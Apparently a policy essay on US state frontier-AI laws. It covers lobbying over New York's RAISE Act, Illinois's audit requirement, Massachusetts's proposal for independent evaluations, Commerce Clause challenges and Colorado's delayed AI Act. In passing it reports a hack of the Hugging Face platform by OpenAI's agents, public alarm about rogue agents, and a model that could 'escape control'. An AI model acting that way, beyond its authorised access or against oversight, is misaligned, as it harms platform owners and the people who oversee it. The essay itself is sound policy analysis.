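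Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". Bores said it proved that California's "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", as some in the industry had hoped it would be. Both claims were defensible on paper in December 2025, when only New York and California had such laws, although New York's lacked California's whistleblower protections. Illinois overtook New York in July 2026 by requiring the yearly audit that New York's legislators had dropped.

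### The case against the original bill

Hochul wrote in her signing memo that the June version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She had a point, because the bill required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risk and defined neither word. However, courts interpret "reasonable" in many areas of law, and Hochul could have asked for definitions, but the deal removed the obligations.

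The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities that promotes open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), gave the fullest statement of the industry's objections. In a letter to legislative leaders two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025) said the bill would probably amount to a ban on releasing large open-source models in New York. It argued that companies cannot foresee or control what others do with the models they publish, and that New York businesses would have to pay for models they could otherwise get for free.

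This is partly right. A developer cannot recall published weights, so it would have had to decide before release whether the risk was unreasonable. If the attorney general later persuaded a court that it had decided wrongly, it could have been fined up to $10 million. But the letter exaggerated the developer's responsibility for other people's actions. Under the June version, harm caused by someone else counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The bill also gave injured people no right to sue.

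The AI Alliance also warned that AI developers might leave New York. As with SB 1047, moving would not have exempted them, because the act covered any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer would more plausibly withdraw a free model from New York than a paid one, since it would lose no sales by withdrawing a free model.

The letter's other main argument was that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less of it. The final law nevertheless kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and it dropped the distillation clause, the only part of the bill designed to reach smaller models.

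### Who lobbied, and what did they spend?

The best-documented spending came from the American Innovators Network. Transformer found that the network had contracts worth more than $250,000 with firms lobbying in Albany and around the state in 2025. One firm, J Strategies, offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to campaign on social media and through petitions. The network also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. Dayen, editor of The American Prospect, reports that the group also sent New Yorkers mass text messages.

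The AI Alliance started advertising against the bill on November 23, less than a month before Hochul's deadline. The advertisements cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and could have reached more than two million people, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). The group claimed in them that the bill would slow an industry "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs".

The alliance's members include Meta and IBM, which is based just north of New York City. New York University, Cornell and several universities elsewhere are also members. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none answered the question. The universities had little reason of their own to oppose the bill, which already exempted academic research. The final law added an exemption for Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state set up with its universities.

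These sums are tiny for the companies involved. The deal cut the maximum fine for a single first violation by $9 million, about 25 times the roughly $350,000 that the American Innovators Network is known to have put into lobbying contracts and advertising in New York. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also had their own lobbyists in Albany. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that the two companies concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act.

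Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who was running for reelection in 2026. On October 3, while the bill awaited her decision, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in Manhattan that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul also went to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, the trade group for New York's technology companies. Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had put off deciding so she could collect from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions.

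We can't tell from the fundraising whose money mattered, because the side that raised the known $250,000 lost most of what it wanted. A super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president may have had more influence. It began running ads against Bores, who was running for Congress, the same week Hochul sent her redline. One person who had seen the redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is only a guess by somebody unhappy with the outcome, but it fits earlier theories that politicians respond to the prospect of spending as well as to money already spent.

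Supporters of the bill could point to strong public backing. Of 79 letters to legislators, 73 favored it. Transformer and the San Francisco Public Press both cite a finding that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, but neither names the pollster or gives the question asked. If Culpepper is right about issues that few people follow closely, that support put pressure on Hochul to sign some version of the bill, but very little on her choice of details.

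### New York's own technology lobby asked for less than Hochul offered

Tech:NYC had told the New York Times that it wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's SB 53. Privately, it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language, according to Lapowsky's sources, but Hochul's proposal left out those preferences. If local industry had been dictating the terms, we would expect her proposal to reflect what it wanted.

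Hochul had other reasons to copy SB 53. The text already existed, the companies already had to comply with it, and she could defend it as a common standard. Samuels made that case after the signing, when Tech:NYC (2025) called the deal "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". In the week of the redline, President Trump also said he would sign an executive order against state AI laws, so a law that matched California's may have looked safer than one that went further.

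Technology companies influenced the RAISE Act even if nobody in Albany was following their instructions. They had negotiated the definitions and fines in California's SB 53 a few months earlier, so when Hochul adopted that text, she also adopted the terms they had won. The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions New York borrowed, including the rule on stolen model weights, match California's wording by about 95 percent.

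Copying another state's law often helps residents who would otherwise have no protection. It helps New Yorkers less, because anyone can read the frameworks that developers publish for California. New York's version mainly adds a second attorney general who can sue, a faster deadline and an office that can write rules.

### Was Wall Street involved?

The organized opposition to the RAISE Act came from the technology industry. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* lists six technology groups, two think tanks and a researcher as signatories of a joint letter against the bill. The most detailed accounts of the lobbying, by Transformer, Dayen, Field and the San Francisco Public Press, do not mention any bank or insurer, SIFMA (the trade association for securities firms) or the Partnership for New York City (which represents the city's largest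 employers). These reporters were writing about technology companies and could have missed a bank that lobbied quietly, but somebody would probably have noticed if finance had led the campaign.

Venture capital, a kind of finance, was heavily involved. Gounardes said that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the December negotiations, though some venture capital firms wrote in support of the bill. But Andreessen Horowitz and Conway are Californian and were defending their investments in AI companies, so their involvement doesn't support the idea that New York regulates AI the way its banks want.

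Banks had little reason to fight the RAISE Act because it barely affects them. Suppose a New York bank with $50 billion in revenue downloads an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses another 10^23 operations to adapt it for fraud detection. Under the final law, the adapted model is a frontier model because the original training counts toward the threshold. But a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times what the bank used, so the bank is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the act.

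A bank that trained a general-purpose model of that size would have duties under the law. Its lending revenue would make it a "large" developer, while a startup with an identical model and no sales would have only the lighter duties. But a bank can buy access to a frontier model instead of training one, and the law covers only general-purpose models, so a specialized trading model of any size would not count.

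Banks might even have gained from a stricter bill. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and banks are obvious targets for both. Early warning of a stolen model would have been useful to them. By Olson's reasoning, a few large banks with a lot to lose should organize, yet the published accounts do not list them among the bill's supporters either. Perhaps they thought the danger was remote, or expected their own security to handle it.

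### Why a financial regulator oversees AI developers

The choice of the Department of Financial Services is probably not evidence of Wall Street's influence, although it looks like it. In the June version, developers would have sent their reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The December deal added the new office, which Gounardes counted as a gain for his side. State officials said the office would build on the department's existing work, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025).

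The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with confidential reports from large companies and with cybersecurity rules. The final law borrows several practices from financial regulation. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, and privately held developers must name every owner with a stake of 5 percent or more. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. The department also divides the cost of running the office among the developers, much as it charges banks and insurers for their supervision. This protects the office from state budget cuts, although an agency funded by a handful of companies may come to depend on their goodwill.

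A financial regulator can also use systems that already connect it to other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes passing confidential AI safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The department's two roles already overlap, as it has told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. The RAISE Act lets the office share incident reports with other government bodies but does not expressly authorize it to pass them to the banks.

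The office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which would revive an idea from SB 1047. By November the office had opened registration for large developers, who must sign up by January 1, 2027. On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

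### Laws that suited other New York industries

In the weeks around signing the RAISE Act, Hochul signed three other AI bills and vetoed a health data privacy bill that many organizations had called unworkable, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. Technology groups had asked her in June to block both that bill and the RAISE Act.

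Two of the bills she signed resemble Tennessee's and California's laws on voice and likeness. One requires advertisers to tell consumers when an advertisement uses an AI-generated performer. The other restricts the commercial use of dead people's names, images and likenesses. Both benefit actors and their heirs, and New York has many working actors.

The advertising law also burdens a local industry. Advertising has been centered in Manhattan for a century, and New York's agencies have to make the disclosures. But a disclosure costs an agency very little, and an agency that objects has to explain why consumers shouldn't know that the person on the screen isn't real.

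## Do states that host no frontier developer pass stricter safety laws?

Illinois and Massachusetts give some support to the idea that states without a frontier developer pass stricter safety laws. No frontier developer has its headquarters in either state. Illinois enacted the country's strictest catastrophic-risk law in July 2026, and the Massachusetts Senate voted that month for a proposal that goes further. But most states without a frontier developer have passed no such law, and California also moved toward stricter rules in 2026, so having little to lose can't be the whole explanation.

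### What Illinois added to California's law

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 and the House by 110–0, according to a Tech Jacks Solutions timeline. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes that Governor Pritzker signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

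Most of the text of Illinois's law came from other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that California, New York and Illinois all use the "same core regulatory template". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the definition of catastrophic risk and the two size thresholds from California's SB 53. It also takes several provisions from New York, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the rule that large developers name their main owners and share the cost of supervision.

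Illinois copied the weak points too, including the narrow rule on stolen model weights. In the earlier example, Illinois would get its report on November 4, the same day as New York.

The main addition is the yearly third-party audit, which starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if that is later. It works like this:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
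2. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may ban note-taking or insist that the auditor read them on its premises.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

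A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as one that fails to report an incident, and only the attorney general can sue. All three states let companies meet some duties by following equivalent federal requirements, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the only one where those requirements must include independent audits.

The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework begins a year later, along with the audits. Illinois will therefore require less on frameworks in 2027 than California already does. This makes little practical difference, because the same companies must publish frameworks for California anyway.

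### Who opposed the Illinois audits?

NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. They argued that requiring audits was premature without certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

The shortage of auditors is a problem, but companies and auditors have about 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits to address it. The lack of agreed safety standards matters less, because an Illinois auditor mostly compares what a company did with what it said it would do. A vague framework is a bigger obstacle, because an auditor will struggle to find a breach if a company promises only to consider suitable precautions.

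Illinois also had a bill on liability, SB 3444, which OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed. Under it, frontier developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that this covered cases in which AI helped someone create or use a biological or nuclear weapon. SB 315 contains no such exemption, and the version the Illinois Senate passed says it does not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law.

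Developers lobbied in Illinois even though the state had no developer headquarters to protect. A state law that applies to companies wherever they are based gives them a reason to lobby in any state.

### How an evaluation differs from an audit

The Massachusetts Senate wants large developers to undergo independent evaluations as well as audits. To see the difference, suppose a developer's framework says it will add safeguards to any model that passes 80 percent of a set of tests on making biological weapons. The company runs the tests, and its model passes 60 percent, so it releases the model without extra safeguards.

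An auditor would check that the company ran the tests, applied its own threshold and published the results. The company did all three, so it passes the audit. An evaluator would ask whether the model is dangerous. They might find that the model passes 85 percent of the tests when somebody gives it better tools and instructions, or they might conclude that 60 percent is already too high.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, which checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. Fowler said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

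Comparing the audit to a car inspection is too favorable to the audit, because the state decides what a car inspection covers, while an Illinois developer writes most of its own checklist. The part about the engine is fairer, because evaluators would get access to a company's most capable models and could question its staff.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry lawmakers. But Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Senator Rush's July 23 amendment, published as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), details the evaluations, and its main terms match Ryan's description of what the Senate passed. It bases the timing of evaluations on the calendar and a company's risk reports, and does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing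 a model. Evaluations could still cause delays by taking up engineers' time, or because a company didn't want to release a model shortly before a critical report.

Anthropic takes the opposite view of the proposal. "AI companies should not be grading their own homework," said Brian Peters, its head of government affairs for North America, at an event the company sponsored (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). His analogy supports evaluations over audits, since under an audit the company still sets its own tests and judges the results, and the outsider only checks that it followed its own procedures. Peters also said the government needs the power to act when a company's safety claims turn out to be false. The Massachusetts proposal would not let the state stop a dangerous model.

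Google's objection is harder to answer. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, Google argues that no testing standards exist yet, so companies can't be sure of the results or whether they comply. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same model. Rush's amendment requires the attorney general, within a year, to publish standards for who may act as an evaluator and to look into licensing evaluators. Evaluations could start before those standards exist, and the standards would cover evaluators' qualifications, not their tests.

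Cost seems a weaker objection. The nonprofit evaluator METR needed about $400,000 worth of AI use to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026). If an evaluation cost that much, three a year would cost $1.2 million, or 0.24 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Staff time would add to this, and the cost of investigating one incident is only a rough guide to the cost of a full evaluation.

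Evaluators' independence may be harder to secure. Under the amendment, evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, but the developer pays them at market rates unless the state arranges other funding. An evaluator who wants to be hired again in four months therefore has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the amendment requires evaluators to publish their reports and disclose their funding, and it lets the attorney general rate the quality of their work.

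### What the Massachusetts legislature has done so far

Massachusetts legislators also started from California's text. Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) describes a frontier bill, S.2630, as modeled on SB 53. In 2026 Senator Barry Finegold sponsored similar AI rules and got them into a much larger economic development bill.

The House had already passed its version, H.5576, by 148–2 on July 8, without any frontier AI provisions. Representative Cusack of Braintree had proposed adding some in *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which combined yearly audits with evaluations every 180 days. The amendment was stricter than any law now in force in two respects. It counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody got hurt, so the developer in the earlier example would have had to report by March 25. It also covered companies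 that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever their revenue, which would close part of the gap that New York's law leaves for developers with little revenue.

The Senate passed its own version shortly after midnight on July 24. By then the bill was a $575.4 million borrowing package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The Senate's budget committee had already included a chapter on frontier AI, and Rush's amendment added the audits, the evaluations and a public risk report that developers would have to update every 180 days. California's legislators, by contrast, had removed the audits from SB 53 late in the process a year earlier.

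| | Illinois, SB 315 | Massachusetts, Senate proposal | Massachusetts, House amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent evaluation of the models | No | At least every 120 days | At least every 180 days |
| Earliest start | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
| Status | Law | In negotiation | Not in the bill that the House passed |

The House rejected the Senate's text on July 30, and both chambers appointed members to a conference committee to negotiate a single version. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026) lists three members from each chamber, including Finegold. The House bill left out the AI provisions, and either side can refuse a deal, so the provisions need the agreement of the House members.

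New rules allow the legislature to vote on such compromises after July 31 (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). Unfinished bills expire when the term ends on January 5, 2027. In November the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted that legislators would finish all 13 bills then in negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). On December 3 the economic development bill was still stuck, and 12 bills were left. The House's chief negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said that legislators might not finish them all, while the Senate's budget chair was optimistic (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

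Putting AI rules in an economic development bill can help them pass. Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a Senate press release, lists them alongside two-family zoning and safety rules for e-bikes, so a legislator who wants the housing has a reason to accept the AI rules. But negotiators can also trade the AI rules away, in talks that few voters follow. Culpepper's work on low-profile issues suggests that industry will do well at this stage.

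Massachusetts also has an economic stake in AI, even without a frontier developer. Ryan reports that Governor Maura Healey and other leaders were trying to build up the region's AI sector and stop startup talent from leaving. Healey's original economic development proposal did not include the safeguards. Lindblom's argument about jobs applies to companies a state hopes to attract as well as those it already has. Finegold doesn't accept that safeguards conflict with growing the sector: "We can have a robust AI economy and have adequate guardrails."

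### Michigan and other states

CSIS lists Michigan's HB 4668 with the bills from California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts as a sign of emerging agreement that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. Michigan has not enacted the bill. *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window* (Begay and Jackson, 2026) reports that the House's chance to advance its own bills effectively ended in the first week of December 2026. A House bill that had not passed the chamber by then is probably dead for this session.

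Michigan is a useful comparison because Republicans control its House and Democrats control its Senate and governorship. No frontier developer is headquartered there, so if states with little to lose are freer to act, Michigan should be as free as Illinois.

In the Brookings study of which states introduce many AI bills, Maryland and New Jersey had the same political and economic traits as California, Illinois and New York. But neither hosts a frontier developer's headquarters, and neither has a catastrophic-risk law. A strict law may be easier to pass in a state without developers, but legislators still need a reason to write one. Illinois legislators had more than one proposal to choose from, including a separate bill, HB 3506, that would have created an *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*.

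### How can Illinois regulate a company in San Francisco?

Under Illinois's SB 315, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois. A large developer that offers its model to people in Chicago therefore has to comply, wherever its engineers work.

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have long read into it an implied limit on state laws, even where Congress has not acted. Under this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a law that treats everyone alike can be struck down if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

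The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very tight pens, even if the pigs were raised in other states. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from elsewhere, so the law mostly changed how farmers in states like Iowa worked. The producers argued that a state may not control business beyond its borders in this way. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that practical effects in other states do not automatically make a state law invalid.

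That decision helps Illinois, but it left the balancing test in place. The producers lost 5–4, yet five justices thought they had plausibly described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them because she thought courts could not weigh the moral benefits of animal welfare against economic costs. A challenge to an AI law might go differently, since judges are more used to weighing costs against public safety. But protecting residents from mass-casualty attacks is a much stronger local benefit than most.

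A developer could also argue that SB 315 discriminates, because all the companies that bear its main costs are from out of state. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), about a Maryland law that barred oil producers and refiners from running gas stations. Maryland had no oil producers or refiners of its own, but the Court held that this did not make the law discriminatory. States with no frontier developers are in much the same position.

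Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in the answer because it invests in AI companies, argues that the dormant Commerce Clause is "far from dormant" after *Ross* and that some recent state AI proposals are vulnerable to it. Its argument looks stronger against Massachusetts than against Illinois. Rush's amendment requires risk reports on models that a company uses only internally, if they are much more capable than the ones it has released. The California law in *Ross* covered only pork sold in California, while the amendment covers models that aren't sold in Massachusetts. Massachusetts could reply that an internal model can still harm its residents if somebody steals it or it escapes control, but no court has ruled on that argument.

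### Why one strict state can affect the whole country

A large developer may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere because it can't comply with many of them in one state alone. A company trains one model for all its customers, and it would be odd to give people in Boston a safer version than people in Dallas. A report published for Massachusetts is also available to readers in Texas. Political scientists call this pattern the "California effect" because car makers adopted California's emissions limits in cars they sold elsewhere.

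A company could avoid the rules by leaving the state's market, but this would rarely be worth the lost revenue. A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in annual US revenue, spread evenly by population, would lose roughly $200 million a year by leaving Massachusetts, which has about 2 percent of the country's people. Staying would cost it $1.2 million for three evaluations at $400,000 each.

Some duties do not spread in this way. Ohio learns nothing from a confidential incident report to Illinois unless Illinois shares it. Whistleblower protection is the clearest case. A host state can do far more here than any other, because employment law usually follows the place of work and most of the employees who could expose a frontier developer work in California. Illinois copied SB 53's protections, but they may not help an engineer in San Francisco much.

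OpenAI's strongest argument against the Massachusetts proposal is that it would add to the differences between state laws. In letters to lawmakers in August, the company asked them to copy Illinois and warned of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Fragmentation is a fair concern when two laws conflict or require separate paperwork for the same thing, but it matters less when one law is only stricter than the other. A company that commissions an evaluation every 120 days would also satisfy a state that required one every 180 days, if both states accepted the same evaluators.

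### Why did these states go further?

Copying explains much of what these laws have in common, and perhaps some of their strictness. Each new sponsor can start from the last state's text, which companies already have to follow, and add something to claim credit for. New York added the shorter deadline, and Illinois added audits. The audit clause in Rush's amendment repeats the Illinois clause almost word for word. On this account, Illinois has the strictest law because it passed its law third, and its lack of frontier developers is a coincidence.

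The two explanations are hard to separate because Illinois both legislated late and had no frontier developers. The best test would be a host state that legislated again after 2025, as California is doing. In early September 2026, its legislature passed a framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that can test frontier models before release, as Albergotti describes. Newsom was pursuing mandatory safety standards at the same time. In December, legislators were considering an "Assure Act" that would also extend the state's rules to more companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). If California enacts mandatory outside audits, the timing of a law will look more important than where the developers are.

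Rising public concern could explain why later laws are stricter everywhere. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers increasingly see fighting the AI industry as an electoral advantage, and that the Hugging Face attack caused alarm about rogue agents. Colin Mahony, who runs a cybersecurity company in Boston, told the Axios event that "when Mom starts asking questions about frontier models", something has changed. But these reports date from September and the Illinois legislature voted in May, so public concern fits California's change of course better than it fits the Illinois vote.

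Company support may have been the most important factor in Illinois. Because the two best-known frontier developers favored SB 315, legislators could vote for it without looking hostile to the AI industry, and the trade groups that still opposed it could not claim to speak for the companies with the most at stake. In Massachusetts, OpenAI and Google oppose the evaluations and the House has not agreed to them, as we would expect if developers' support matters more than their location. The Illinois law may also have made the Massachusetts proposal harder to pass, since OpenAI accepts that law and can now present it as the reasonable alternative.

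Two states are too few to settle this, and the result in Massachusetts may be hard to interpret. If the negotiators finish the economic development bill but drop the evaluations, industry opposition will be a likely reason, though they may not explain why. If the whole bill expires on January 5 along with others that have nothing to do with AI, its failure will provide very little evidence about the influence of AI companies.

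## How do industries that use AI change the bills aimed at them?

Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers and landlords mostly buy AI instead of building it, and laws on automated decisions regulate them as buyers. Industries that already have a regulator tend to ask for an exemption. Other industries push to replace duties to prevent discrimination with duties to tell people about the software. Colorado's legislature has granted much of what both groups wanted. Its 2024 AI Act, the broadest state law on automated decisions, never took effect.

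### What Colorado's 2024 act required

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's job, schooling, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It regulated developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them.

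The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. That term included unlawful differences in impact, so a company could break the law without meaning to discriminate. Developers had to give their customers documentation on each system's training data, limitations and bias evaluation. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year and tell people before using a system to help make a decision about them. After turning someone down, a deployer had to explain why, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal. A developer or deployer that discovered its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

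Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. A landlord with 30 employees who bought software to score rental applicants could have used this exception but would still have had to tell applicants about the software and explain each refusal.

### How a company can comply with a law by answering to another regulator

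Insurance lobbyists got most of their industry exempted from the act before it passed, according to *Less Drama, More Substance* (Snow and Furman, 2024), a report from Hall & Evans, a law firm that lobbied for the exemption. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their successes to clients, but the text of the act supports this account.

Under the exemption, known as "deemed compliance", the law treats a company already under another regulator as meeting the new requirements. In Colorado, an insurer "is in full compliance with this part 17" (the AI Act) if it "is subject to the requirements of" the state's 2021 law on insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms. The same clause covered companies that develop AI systems for insurers.

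On a plain reading, the AI Act exempted any insurer that the 2021 law covered, even one that did not obey it. The insurance commissioner could act against an insurer that broke the 2021 law, but the attorney general could not enforce the AI Act against it. Insurance associations had resisted the 2021 law, but three years later it protected their members from the stricter AI Act.

The clause for banks was less generous. A bank counted as compliant only if a regulator examined it under published rules on high-risk AI that were "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" Colorado's. The rules also had to require the bank to audit its AI regularly for discrimination and mitigate any the AI caused. The bank had to prove it qualified, and the act did not name any rules that met the test.

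Clauses like these have a reasonable purpose. An insurance commissioner knows how insurers set prices, and two agencies might demand incompatible tests of the same model. The 2021 law on insurers requires them to test for unfair discrimination and, according to Snow and Furman, to correct any harm they find. But under these clauses, people's protection depends on the other regulator's rules, which may be weaker or may change later without anyone amending the AI law.

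Employers and landlords could not easily ask for the same treatment. Anti-discrimination law applies to them, but no agency routinely examines their hiring or rental software the way an insurance commissioner can examine pricing models, so they had to seek changes to the act itself.

### Why Colorado delayed its own law

The act passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed it on May 17, 2024. In his signing letter, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to improve the act before it took effect in February 2026. A week later, trade associations representing thousands of companies in Colorado told Polis that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed", in *SB24-205 Industry Letter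 to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) from AFSA, a trade group for consumer lenders. By contrast, the attorney general's office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

Start-ups joined the opposition late. According to PYMNTS, privacy lawyer David Stauss recalled that critics at first called the bill "incredibly business-friendly", and that start-ups and venture capital firms turned against it almost immediately after it passed. The bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks, which left small companies little time to notice it. If Olson and Culpepper are right, we should expect such companies to miss a technical bill and organize once its costs become obvious.

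Rodriguez tried and failed to soften the act in the 2025 regular session, and a late effort to postpone it also failed. Polis then put the act on the agenda of an August special session that was mainly about a budget shortfall. The session drew four rival bills on the act and more than 150 lobbyists, according to *Colorado's AI Act* in Business Law Today.

By the night of Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez seemed to have a deal, but it collapsed over an amendment that would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for discrimination. A victim could then have collected the full damages from either one. Suppose a court awards a rejected tenant $100,000 and finds the landlord 80 percent at fault and the software company 20 percent. If the landlord is bankrupt, the tenant could collect the whole $100,000 from the software company. Without joint and several liability, the company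 would owe $20,000.

Rodriguez blamed the technology industry, telling the Senate that businesses, unions, educators and consumer groups had reached agreement but that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Businesses that use AI seem to have been less united behind the deal than Rodriguez suggested. In The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce complained that the liability rules would have raised legal risks "for all businesses". Users of AI also had their own reason to object, because a landlord, for example, could have ended up paying for a bankrupt software company's mistakes.

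Colorado legislators reached no deal, so they only moved the AI Act's start date to June 30, 2026. The Senate approved the delay 32–2 and the House 48–14, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 act with Rodriguez, took her name off the bill in protest.

Local users of AI wanted more time for different reasons. School boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February. The Boulder Chamber reported that some businesses were pausing expansions or thinking about leaving the state, the kind of pressure Lindblom described. Nobody published a count of these businesses, so legislators had to rely on the chamber's account.

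### The lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court in April 2026 to block the act. Its complaint raised six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The company argued mainly that the First Amendment protects its work on AI models as a form of expression. According to xAI, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change its training data and its instructions to the model to suit the state's views.

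On April 24 the US Justice Department moved to join the case. This was its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, and it followed from President Trump's executive order against such laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection both by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race and sex and by exempting some uses of AI meant to increase diversity.

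No court ruled on whether the act was constitutional before Colorado replaced it, but a federal court issued an order on April 27 that temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed he would not enforce the old act that summer.

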